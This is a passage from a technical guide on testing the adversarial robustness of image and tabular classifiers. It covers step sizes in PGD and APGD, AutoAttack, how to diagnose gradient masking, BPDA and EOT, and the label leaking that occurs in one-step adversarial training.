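| Alpha of 1, N = min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) | 1.25ε | 1.25ε | 1.25ε |
| Alpha of 2, N = 10 | 5ε | 2.5ε | 1.25ε |
| Alpha of ε/4, N = 10 | 2.5ε | 2.5ε | 2.5ε |
| Alpha of 2.5ε/N | 2.5ε | 2.5ε | 2.5ε |

These figures are the maximum distance an input value can move, and a value whose gradient keeps changing sign ends up much closer to its starting point. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that, with some standard step sizes, the perturbations never reached the limit, so the effective epsilon was significantly lower than the nominal one. It proposes choosing alpha as if each input value took a random walk, moving up or down with equal probability at each step. The typical distance from the start after N steps is alpha × √N instead of alpha × N.

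For the max norm, the paper makes alpha large enough for the input value that moves furthest to reach the edge, and then doubles it for safety. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 16 steps, this gives an alpha of about 0.11ε. Requiring only one value to reach the edge is a low standard, because a strong max-norm attack moves most input values a long way. Under the same random-walk assumption, the typical value would end only 0.46ε from its start. To reach the edge, it would need an alpha of ε/√N, which is ε/4 for 16 steps. Real gradients aren't random, so either alpha is only a rough guide.

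### When the attack doesn't reach far enough

An attack with too little reach can look weaker than FGSM. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, where they attacked a small neural network that labels records of network traffic as normal or malicious. They used the public UNSW-NB15 dataset and rescaled every input feature to a standard deviation of 1. Their robustness index is the network's accuracy averaged over epsilons from 0 to 0.30, the largest they used, so a higher index means a weaker attack.

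In an earlier study, they had been surprised to find PGD weaker than FGSM. To find out why, they kept PGD at ten steps and varied alpha:

| Attack | Alpha | Reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | n/a | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD overtakes FGSM between alpha values of 0.02 and 0.05. The total distance its steps can cover also passes the largest epsilon in that range. With the smallest steps, the attack had almost no effect, and the index of 0.776 is about the same as the 0.774 accuracy that the paper reports for the network on unmodified data.

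Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, arguing that clipping limits PGD when epsilon is small and that ten steps of 0.01 use up the full budget at an epsilon of 0.30. But ten steps of 0.01 cover only 0.10, which is three times the distance needed at an epsilon of 0.033 and a third of the distance needed at 0.30. The attack therefore cannot use the full budget at the large epsilons, not the small ones. They also describe the problem as specific to rescaled tabular data, although the same arithmetic applies to images. They recommend an alpha of epsilon divided by the number of steps, which is an improvement but lets the attack move a total distance of only epsilon.

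The figures come from a single run, so the small difference between the last two rows may be chance. Longer steps clearly did not weaken the attack on this network, even with epsilon at 0.033, where an alpha of 0.10 is three times epsilon and every step is long enough to cross the whole ball.

### When fixed steps go round in circles

More steps don't help once an attack starts to repeat itself. With a fixed alpha and no momentum, each point depends only on the previous one, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will follow the same route again, as it did between (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the two-input example.

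Doldo and colleagues use this fact to stop PGD early. After each step, their program checks whether the model misclassifies the image. If it does, the program stops and records a success. Otherwise it computes a hash of the perturbation, a short number that is practically certain to differ for different perturbations, and compares it with the hashes from earlier steps. If it matches one, the attack is in a cycle. The model has already classified every point in that cycle correctly, so further steps can't change the result.

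The observed cycles were all on the boundary of the ball. Most input values stayed at their limits while the rest jumped back and forth, often between just two points. Cycles of four or more points were more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

They tested the method on 12 robustly trained models from RobustBench, with an alpha of ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image. The robust accuracy was exactly the same as without early stopping, but the savings varied a lot:

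| Dataset | Models tested | Reduction in total steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 90–92% for four models, 42% for one |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 95%, 96% and 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 96% for two models, under 2% for two |

These savings come from the images that the attack failed on, because the ordinary PGD runs in the comparison also stopped as soon as they succeeded. For the two CIFAR-100 models with almost no savings, the attack ran all 1,000 steps on most of those images without entering a cycle.

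Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps on every model, although Doldo and colleagues note that a few images can take thousands. The standard PGD implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox don't check for success along the way, so they run every step. Adding that check is simple and saves most of the computation on a weakly defended model.

A cycle shows that this run has failed, but it doesn't show that the image is robust. A tester can stop the run and use the remaining steps to start again from a random point. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR models with a total of 500 steps per image, and it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Changing alpha can also break a cycle, and an attack can do this automatically.

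### How Auto-PGD adjusts its step

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces APGD, an attack that requires the tester to choose only the number of steps. It starts with an alpha of 2ε, long enough for a single step to cross the ball, and halves alpha when progress slows. This lets the attack explore the ball with long steps before climbing towards a nearby maximum with shorter ones.

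APGD first computes an ordinary clipped sign step from the current point xₖ to a provisional point z. It then adds momentum, a share of the previous move:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

Momentum keeps some of the earlier direction, which dampens the jumps from side to side that such long steps would otherwise cause.

The attack decides whether to halve alpha at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps and the next after another 19%. Each interval is then three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves alpha at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

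- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- Alpha stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles in which the loss rises often enough to pass the first test but never reaches a new high. Whenever APGD halves alpha, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, since a shorter step is most useful near that point.

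The two-input example shows why this helps. With a fixed alpha of 2, plain PGD alternates for ever between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its best loss is 0.8. APGD with a budget of ten steps starts with the same alpha and finds the maximum:

| Step | Alpha | Point after the step | Loss | Action at the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0.80 | |
| 2 | 2 | (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.89 | |
| 3 | 2 | (0.375, 0.375) | 0.82 | |
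| 4 | 2 | (1, 1) | 0.80 | Halve alpha, return to (0.375, 0.375) |
| 5 | 1 | (0.84, 0.84) | 0.97 | |
| 6 | 1 | (1, 0.21) | 1.75 | Halve alpha, stay at the best point |
| 7 | 0.5 | (1, −0.32) | 2.39 | Keep alpha |
| 8 | 0.5 | (1, −0.83) | 3.00 | Keep alpha |
| 9 | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 3.20 | |

The first checkpoint is at step 3, when only two of the three steps have raised the loss. In the published algorithm, the attack takes one more step before acting on the check, so the change appears in the row for step 4.

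APGD's step-size schedule depends on the total step budget, so the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step run differ from a 100-step run. With a larger budget, APGD keeps its steps long for more of the run, and the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. A tester who wants results for both budgets has to run the attack twice.

### How much adaptive steps gain

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step attacks on 43 models trained for max-norm robustness. The fixed-step attacks were PGD with and without momentum, each run with alpha set to ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε. Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced robust accuracy more than all six did on 32 of the 43 models.

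The average gain was small. The best fixed-step attack overall, PGD with momentum and an alpha of ε/4, left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%, and APGD left 54.00%. With the two other losses that they tried, the gap was 1.0 and 1.9 points. A tester who happens to choose a good fixed step loses little, but a good step for one model can be a bad one for another. These are the robust accuracies of four defended CIFAR-10 networks under PGD without momentum and under APGD, all with the cross-entropy loss:

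| Defence | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 1.90% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

On the first network, alpha hardly matters. On the next two, the best fixed step for one is the worst for the other, while APGD nearly matches the best result on both. On the feature-scattering network, however, steps of 2ε beat APGD by almost five points. Croce and Hein suggest that some defences make the gradients so unhelpful that very long steps work better, as a kind of informed random search. No step size solves that problem, which the next section covers.

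In fixed-step attacks run for 1,000 steps on four robust models, the loss soon stopped rising for every step size except the very smallest ones, which didn't reach a better result. Using many steps therefore doesn't show that an attack is strong.

Doldo and colleagues dispute APGD's advantage. In their tests, five of seven CIFAR models had higher robust accuracy under APGD than under fixed-step PGD, by up to 11 points. Croce and Hein also tested one of these models, a CIFAR-10 network listed as Carmon2019. For fixed-step PGD with the same alpha, Doldo and colleagues report 62.02% and Croce and Hein report 61.86%. For APGD, however, Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% and Croce and Hein report 61.47%. Since only the APGD figures disagree, the most likely explanation is a fault in how Doldo and colleagues ran APGD, so their comparison is weak evidence against adaptive steps.

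### APGD inside AutoAttack

APGD supplies two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the combination that Croce and Hein proposed as a minimum test for any new defence:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each. It uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that doesn't change if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
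- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes for up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published models, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Adaptive steps account for only part of this, because the new loss, the target classes and the two other attacks also contributed. APGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss gave an accuracy lower than the reported figure for only 21 of the 49 models.

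Researchers still rely on this design. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) proposes a new defence, evaluates it with AutoAttack, and notes that the number of steps is the only free parameter left in the implementation. The tester still has to make sure this number is large enough.

### A separate step for every input value

APGD changes one alpha that all the input values share. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from December 2025, gives each input value its own step length. It starts from the fact that taking the sign of a gradient entry is the same as dividing the entry by its own size:

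sign(gᵢ) = gᵢ / √(gᵢ²)

The paper replaces gᵢ² with vᵢ, the average of the squares of all the gradients computed so far for that input value. At step t, the value moves by

(α/√t) · gᵢ / √vᵢ

and the attack then clips it as usual. (The paper also adds a tiny constant to vᵢ to prevent division by zero.) This is AdaGrad, a method that people use to train networks. The v's form the diagonal of a matrix, hence the name. Unlike a sign step, this step gets shorter when an input's gradient becomes much smaller than it used to be, as it typically does near a smooth maximum.

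In the earlier one-input example, with a loss of 6r − r², sign steps of 0.8 kept jumping over the maximum at r = 3. With the same starting alpha, AdaGrad's first four steps are 0.80, 0.47, 0.34 and 0.26. AdaGrad would eventually settle at the maximum, but these steps only take it to r = 1.87, where the loss is 7.7. The sign attack reaches a loss of 8.96 in the same number of steps.

The shrinking factor 1/√t therefore reduces how far an input can move. If an input's gradient stays constant, ten AdaGrad steps cover only about five times alpha. The experiments use ten steps and an alpha of ε/10, so if the code follows the formula, such an input would stop about halfway to the edge. This method needs a larger starting alpha than sign steps do.

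The paper's main method, AdaMI, applies the same idea to momentum. It keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same total size, and divides each entry of this sum by the square root of a running average of that entry's past squared values. Neither method requires choosing the total number of steps in advance, unlike APGD or a rule such as 2.5ε/N.

For AdaMI, the paper proves that the loss at the average of the points visited approaches the highest loss in the ball. The proof assumes that the loss is concave in the ball, meaning that it never curves upwards along any line, which the paper justifies by the ball's small size. The two-input loss breaks this assumption because it has two separate maxima, and Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around real images too.

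The experiments show little about whether adaptive step sizes improve robustness tests. On a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, with an epsilon of 8/255, iterative FGSM already fooled the model on 99.6% of images, which left little room for improvement by AdaGrad (99.8%) or AdaMI (100%). The gains were mainly in transfer to other models, which a later section covers. A harder test used the same perturbation against three networks at once. AdaGrad raised the success rates of iterative FGSM by 2 to 4 points, from 91.9%, 84.4% and 80.1% to 94.2%, 88.0% and 83.5%. Strongly defended networks would be a better test, because fixed-step attacks leave more room for improvement on them.

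### A procedure for testing

No single rule works for every model, so a tester should try several values of the step size alpha and increase the number of steps N until adding more no longer changes the results.

1. Choose a range of step sizes, such as ε/10, ε/4 and ε. Start with enough steps for the smallest alpha to reach 2ε, which is 20 for ε/10.
2. Run the attack with each alpha. Check the label after every step, and record the step at which the model first misclassifies each image.
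3. Double N, keeping each alpha fixed, until robust accuracy stops falling for every alpha.
4. If the best result comes from the smallest or largest alpha, extend the range in that direction.
5. Count an image as robust only if it survives every run.

Keeping alpha fixed matters in the third step because, under the rule alpha = 2.5ε/N, doubling N also halves alpha and leaves the reach unchanged, so the tester can't tell which change had an effect. A fixed alpha also saves computation, because an 80-step run includes the 20-step and 40-step runs from the same starting point, and one run gives all three results.

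*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that running PGD for 2,000 steps didn't significantly change the accuracy of its models, and neither did ten random restarts. This suggests that N was large enough, but it is little evidence that alpha was well chosen. An attack stuck in a cycle also gives the same accuracy however long it runs, so the tester has to vary both N and alpha.

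APGD is a useful comparison. If it finds clearly more errors than the best fixed-step run, the range of step sizes was too narrow or the runs were too short.

A test report should give alpha and N together, because "PGD with 100 steps" could mean a reach of 0.5ε or 25ε, depending on alpha. It should also give epsilon, the input scale, the starting point and the number of restarts. Robust accuracy should be reported for each combination of alpha and N, not just the lowest figure, so readers can see whether it had stopped falling.

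## Recognising an attack that has failed

High robust accuracy can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. Tuning alpha and N rules out attacks that stop too early or take badly chosen steps, but not gradient masking, where gradient attacks miss existing adversarial examples because the gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions. Smaller steps do not fix this, because an accurate linear prediction is only useful if the gradient leads towards a misclassified input.

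In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

### A misleading slope around the image

Suppose an attack changes one input value by r, with an epsilon of 8 grey levels. The loss has a slope of −1 between r = −1 and r = 1, and a slope of 1 everywhere else. It is 0 at r = 0, has a local maximum of 1 at r = −1, and reaches its highest value, 6, at r = 8.

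The gradient at the original input points left, towards the small peak. With an alpha of 0.4, iterative FGSM moves to −0.4, −0.8 and −1.2, then alternates between the last two points with a loss of 0.8. A smaller alpha only brings it closer to the small peak. With any alpha between 1 and 8, the attack keeps stepping left past the peak and returning to 0. An alpha of 16 finds the maximum, but only by accident, because the attack moves to the left edge of the ball and then to the right edge.

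A random start is a better remedy. With small steps, every start to the right of 1 leads to the maximum. These starts make up 44% of the ball, so ten random starts would all miss the maximum only about three times in a thousand.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this kind of sharp curvature near the data points of a real network. They studied an Inception v3 model that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step adversarial examples. (The next section covers how such training causes the curvature.) One of their attacks first moves every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction and then takes one gradient step of ε/2. They compared it with other attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images, all aimed at the least likely class with an epsilon of 16/256:

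| Attack | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on another network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained model looks almost immune if judged by the one-step attack alone. But replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The same replacement made the attack weaker on the ordinary model.

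The trained model's gradients had an average norm of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary model, so a tester who checked only for vanishing gradients would have found nothing wrong.

A milder fault can affect any ReLU network. When a unit's input is just below zero, backpropagation sends no gradient through it, even if a small increase in the input would activate the unit and raise the loss. In *Boosting Gradient for White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) let the gradient through a few such units and blocked it at some units whose inputs were just above zero. Their modified attacks fooled ImageNet classifiers with smaller Euclidean perturbations.

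### Gradients that round to zero

The cross-entropy loss can also fail for purely numerical reasons. If the model assigns probability pᵢ to class i and computes it from a score zᵢ, the input gradient of the loss is

(p_y − 1) · (gradient of z_y) + the sum over wrong classes of pᵢ · (gradient of zᵢ)

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term is tiny. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so tiny terms matter only if rounding turns them into zero. Suppose there are two classes and the true label's score leads by 20. The wrong class then has a probability of about two in a billion, while the single-precision numbers just below 1 are about sixty in a billion apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the first term becomes zero. If the lead exceeds about 104, the wrong class's probability rounds to 0 as well. The whole gradient is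 then zero, so its sign is zero and the attack returns the original image.

A model can reach this state without being robust, because multiplying all its scores by 100 makes every lead a hundred times larger without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein made ordinary PGD much more effective against a CIFAR-10 network whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel by dividing the network's scores by a constant. Without that division, APGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only from 81.30% on unmodified images to 79.67%. AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%.

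The usual remedy is a loss based on the difference between scores (logits). The simplest version is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident. The DLR loss in AutoAttack also divides this difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 10, 7 and 4 and the first class correct, the simple difference is −3 and the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes the difference to −300 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

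The choice of loss can determine whether an attack succeeds. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under targeted APGD with the DLR loss.

Zero gradients can occur without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports them in two-class models trained on voting data, which often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Standard DLR needs a third class score, so the paper uses a modified version. Yu (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identifies underflow and rounding as the main numerical errors and derives a scaling factor that minimises them. With this factor, his version of the loss gave stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the plain score difference and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

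### Components with no useful derivative

Some defences process the image before classifying it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG or reducing the number of grey levels. These operations round values, so their derivative is zero or undefined almost everywhere, and backpropagating through them gives the attacker no useful gradient.

Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, so the loss is correct. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the rounding component with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the component returns nearly the same image it receives, as JPEG compression does, the replacement can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. When they also used the replacement on the forward pass,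 the attack became far weaker, or useless, against the defences they tried this on.

Random components cause a different problem, because each gradient describes only one random draw. If a defence resizes and pads each image at random, the next draw may undo the effect of a step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. One such defence had kept 32.8% accuracy under its authors' strongest attack, and they had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0%, counting an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten random draws.

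A deterministic network can also behave as if random when its output jumps between neighbouring inputs. The k-winners-take-all defence causes such jumps by passing on only the k largest values in a layer. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%. In Croce and Hein's test, APGD reduced accuracy to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with DLR, while FAB, another gradient attack, did not fool the network on any additional image. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. With more queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

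### How a claimed 80% became 30%

Thermometer encoding is a defence designed to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel value with l bits, the k-th of which is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually changes no bits, so the derivative of the encoding is zero almost everywhere.

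The defence was published with its own iterative attack on the encoded values, because ordinary PGD would not work. On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 0.031, a network with the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy under this attack. After adversarial training against seven steps of the same attack, accuracy rose to 80%.

In the defence's original evaluation, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%. An attacker who can see the defended network's weights could use the same examples, so its true robust accuracy could not be above 67%, and any higher accuracy measured under the direct attack was an overestimate.

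Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding on the forward pass. On the backward pass they replaced each bit with a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), where x is the pixel value. The ramp has a slope of 1 wherever the bit is on, so the gradient for a pixel is the sum of the gradients for its active bits. (The paper says that rounding the ramp down recovers the encoding, but it should be rounding up.)

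Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the 80% accuracy with the original attack, then reduced it to 30% with their own. Because they had reproduced the original result, the drop came from the attack and not from a badly copied model. With the encoding but no adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same epsilon, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to training against a weak attack, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

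### What the warning signs prove

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks that don't use the model's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do.
- Attacks with an unlimited epsilon don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Success doesn't rise as epsilon grows.

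Each sign shows that the attack missed something, but the cause can vary. FGSM can also beat PGD because PGD's steps are too short in total to cross the ball, so a tester should first check how far they can reach. The absence of a sign is also weak evidence that the attack worked. Two gradient steps beat one on Tramèr and colleagues' trained model, so the first sign was missing even though the masking was severe.

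A model that shows one of these signs can still have some real robustness. Square Attack found more errors than either version of APGD on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On one of the eight, the network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.56% and APGD reduced it to 90.57%. Gradient-based attacks miss some of this model's adversarial examples, but it still resists most attacks.

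For the third sign, the tester needs to know what accuracy to expect. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same mid-grey. Any classifier must then give them all the same label, so a perfect attack leaves at most 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equal classes. An epsilon of 1 allows any image, so accuracy should be 0%.

The causes differ in what the tester sees and how to respond:

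| Cause | Visible sign | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp curvature near the image | The loss stops rising early, or examples made on another model work better | Compare starts at the image with random starts | Random starts with several restarts |
| Saturated cross-entropy | The loss doesn't rise and many pixels never move | Count exact zeros in the gradient | A loss on score differences |
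| Component without a useful derivative | The gradient is zero or the code returns an error | Run a gradient-free attack | BPDA |
| Random component | The same image gives different losses | Run the same input several times | EOT |
| Output that jumps between nearby inputs | The loss changes a lot after tiny random moves | Compare the loss at many points close to the image | Gradients averaged over nearby points, or a gradient-free attack |

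A weak attack can also hide the difference between two models. Qin and colleagues compared a 40-layer adversarially trained network with one they trained to have a nearly linear loss. Under a 20-step FGSM attack, the two had almost the same accuracy, 56.32% and 56.44%. A much stronger attack, which used score differences and targeted every wrong class in turn, reduced their accuracy to 46.89% and 52.81%.

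### Whether the attack's path predicts robustness

An attack's loss and gradients at each step help a tester find faults in the attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* examines whether they also indicate how robust the model is. It compares three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of greyscale clothing images. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially, with epsilons of 0.1 and 0.2.

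For each network, the study followed 3,000 correctly classified images through 20 PGD steps with an alpha of ε/4 and one random start. It recorded the loss, the cosine between consecutive gradients and the first step at which the label changed. It measured robust accuracy separately, using the best of three starts:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
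|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves at an epsilon of 0.1, ending at 0.388 and 0.440. They are almost equally robust at that epsilon, so we should expect their curves to be similar. The study contrasts these curves with a 60-point gap in the networks' robust accuracy and concludes that the loss along the path doesn't reliably indicate robustness. But that gap appears only at an epsilon of 0.2, so the comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

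The gradient measurements are better evidence. At the same attack epsilon of 0.1, the average cosine at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Two networks with nearly the same robust accuracy can therefore have very different gradient alignment, so a tester can't infer one from the other.

The step at which the label changes separates the networks most clearly, according to the study, but this measure largely repeats robust accuracy. An image that keeps its correct label through all 20 steps is one on which the attack failed. At an epsilon of 0.1, about 85% and 89% of the correctly classified images kept their labels (robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy), which leaves little room for the two networks to differ. The study also used only one small architecture and did not run AutoAttack, so it can't rule out masking in its own models.

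### An order for the checks

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned many of these signs into automatic tests. Checking them in order saves computation, because there is no point attacking ten thousand images if the gradient is zero on ten of them.

1. On about ten images, look for gradients that are exactly zero and for errors in computing them.
2. On the same images, compute the loss at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001. An average change of 10% or more means that the gradient is probably unreliable.
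3. Run the attack on all the images and keep the best point along each path. Several libraries return the last point, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, the attack had found and discarded an adversarial example for 23% of the images.
4. Check whether the best loss still improved during the last ten steps. If that improvement is at least 1% of the total, the attack needs more steps or a different alpha.
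5. If the attack used a substitute for the real model, look for examples that fool the substitute but not the target.
6. If the attack still fails, run it with no limit on epsilon on a few images.

Pintor and colleagues applied these tests to six defences with known errors in their original evaluations, using 100 images for each. They added a seventh, deep neural rejection, to show that the tests also work on models that detect adversarial examples. They also ran APGD without adapting it to the defence:

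| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient rounds to zero | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Output jumps | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
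| Turning a weakness into a strength | Steps shrink with tiny gradients | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Attack did not converge | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Automatic step sizes fixed only some of these faults. APGD cannot attack a model with a non-differentiable component directly, so for JPEG compression it had to attack the undefended network. Even the better of its two results overstated the robust accuracy by 50 points. The DLR loss also did badly on deep neural rejection, where the scores were nearly equal, so the loss divided by a number close to zero.

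*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) points out that BIM tended to beat PGD in the ensemble-diversity paper's evaluation, although the two attacks differ only in their starting point, and takes this as a sign that the attacks had not converged.

In the last test, which is the hardest to interpret, Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a limit on epsilon against six published robust models, using ten images for each. It failed on two to five of the images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They call the published evaluations of these models unreliable. The failures show that APGD can get stuck on such models, but not that the models' reported robust accuracy at 8/255 is far too high.

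In a 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask testers to use varied attacks, adapt them to the defence and check that they have converged. Pintor and colleagues report that researchers mostly neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist and runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images for each model. AutoAttack provides varied attacks, but the tester still has to adapt them to any unusual component.

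*MemLoss* (2025) runs AutoAttack, then PGD with more steps and restarts. Robust accuracy hardly falls as these increase, which is presented as evidence that the model has no gradient masking. The small drop is reasonable evidence that PGD has converged, and restarts help with local curvature. But if cross-entropy gradients round to zero throughout the perturbation ball, measured robust accuracy will stay too high however many steps and restarts PGD uses, so the AutoAttack result is more informative.

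*Auto-ART* (2026) recommends screening for masking before the main evaluation. Its tool combines a measure of how well the attack has converged, a score for ranking models by robustness, and the gap between attacks with and without access to the model's gradients. The combination worked better than any one signal alone. The paper reports that the tool detects masking in 92% of the configurations it flags, which suggests few false alarms but doesn't measure how many masked models it misses. Pintor and colleagues warn that even if none of their own tests finds a fault, a stronger attack may still lower the robust accuracy.

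## Training against one-step attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack on every batch of images, so the amount of computation it takes depends largely on the number of attack steps. Each weight update needs one gradient for the weights and one for each attack step. A ten-step attack therefore requires 11 gradients per update, while FGSM, which takes a single step, requires two.

For part of a training run, FGSM often works about as well as a multi-step attack. But a network can learn a loss surface on which the FGSM step does no harm while multi-step attacks still succeed. The two-input example shows why one-step training allows this. If the loss is 2a + b − 2.2ab, FGSM raises it by 0.8, although the best attack raises it by 3.2. If the loss is 0.6a + 0.6b, FGSM and the best attack both raise it by 1.2. The second model is much more robust, but the first has the lower training loss because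 training only uses the loss at the corner FGSM picks.

### Label leaking

An early sign of trouble was a network that did better on adversarial examples than on ordinary images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with batches of 32 images, half of them adversarial. They drew epsilon at random between 0 and 16 grey levels for each image, because networks trained at one fixed epsilon became robust only to that value. They then attacked each network with the method used to train it:

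| Attack in training and testing | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, away from the true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At an epsilon of 8, the FGSM perturbation raised accuracy by 12 points. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes the perturbation from the true label in one simple, predictable operation, so the network can learn to infer the label from the pattern added to the image. The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

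"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends replacing the true label with the model's own prediction in one-step tests. This replacement was much less useful in training. A network trained that way had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at an epsilon of 8, compared with 37.9% for a network with no adversarial training.

Removing the leak did not make one-step training protect against iterative attacks. A network trained with the least-likely-label step kept 74.5% accuracy under that same step at an epsilon of 8. Under the iterative version of the step, it kept only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Under the basic iterative method, it did slightly worse than the ordinary network (23.5% against 26.4%). Tramèr and colleagues later found sharp curvature close to the images in this kind of network.

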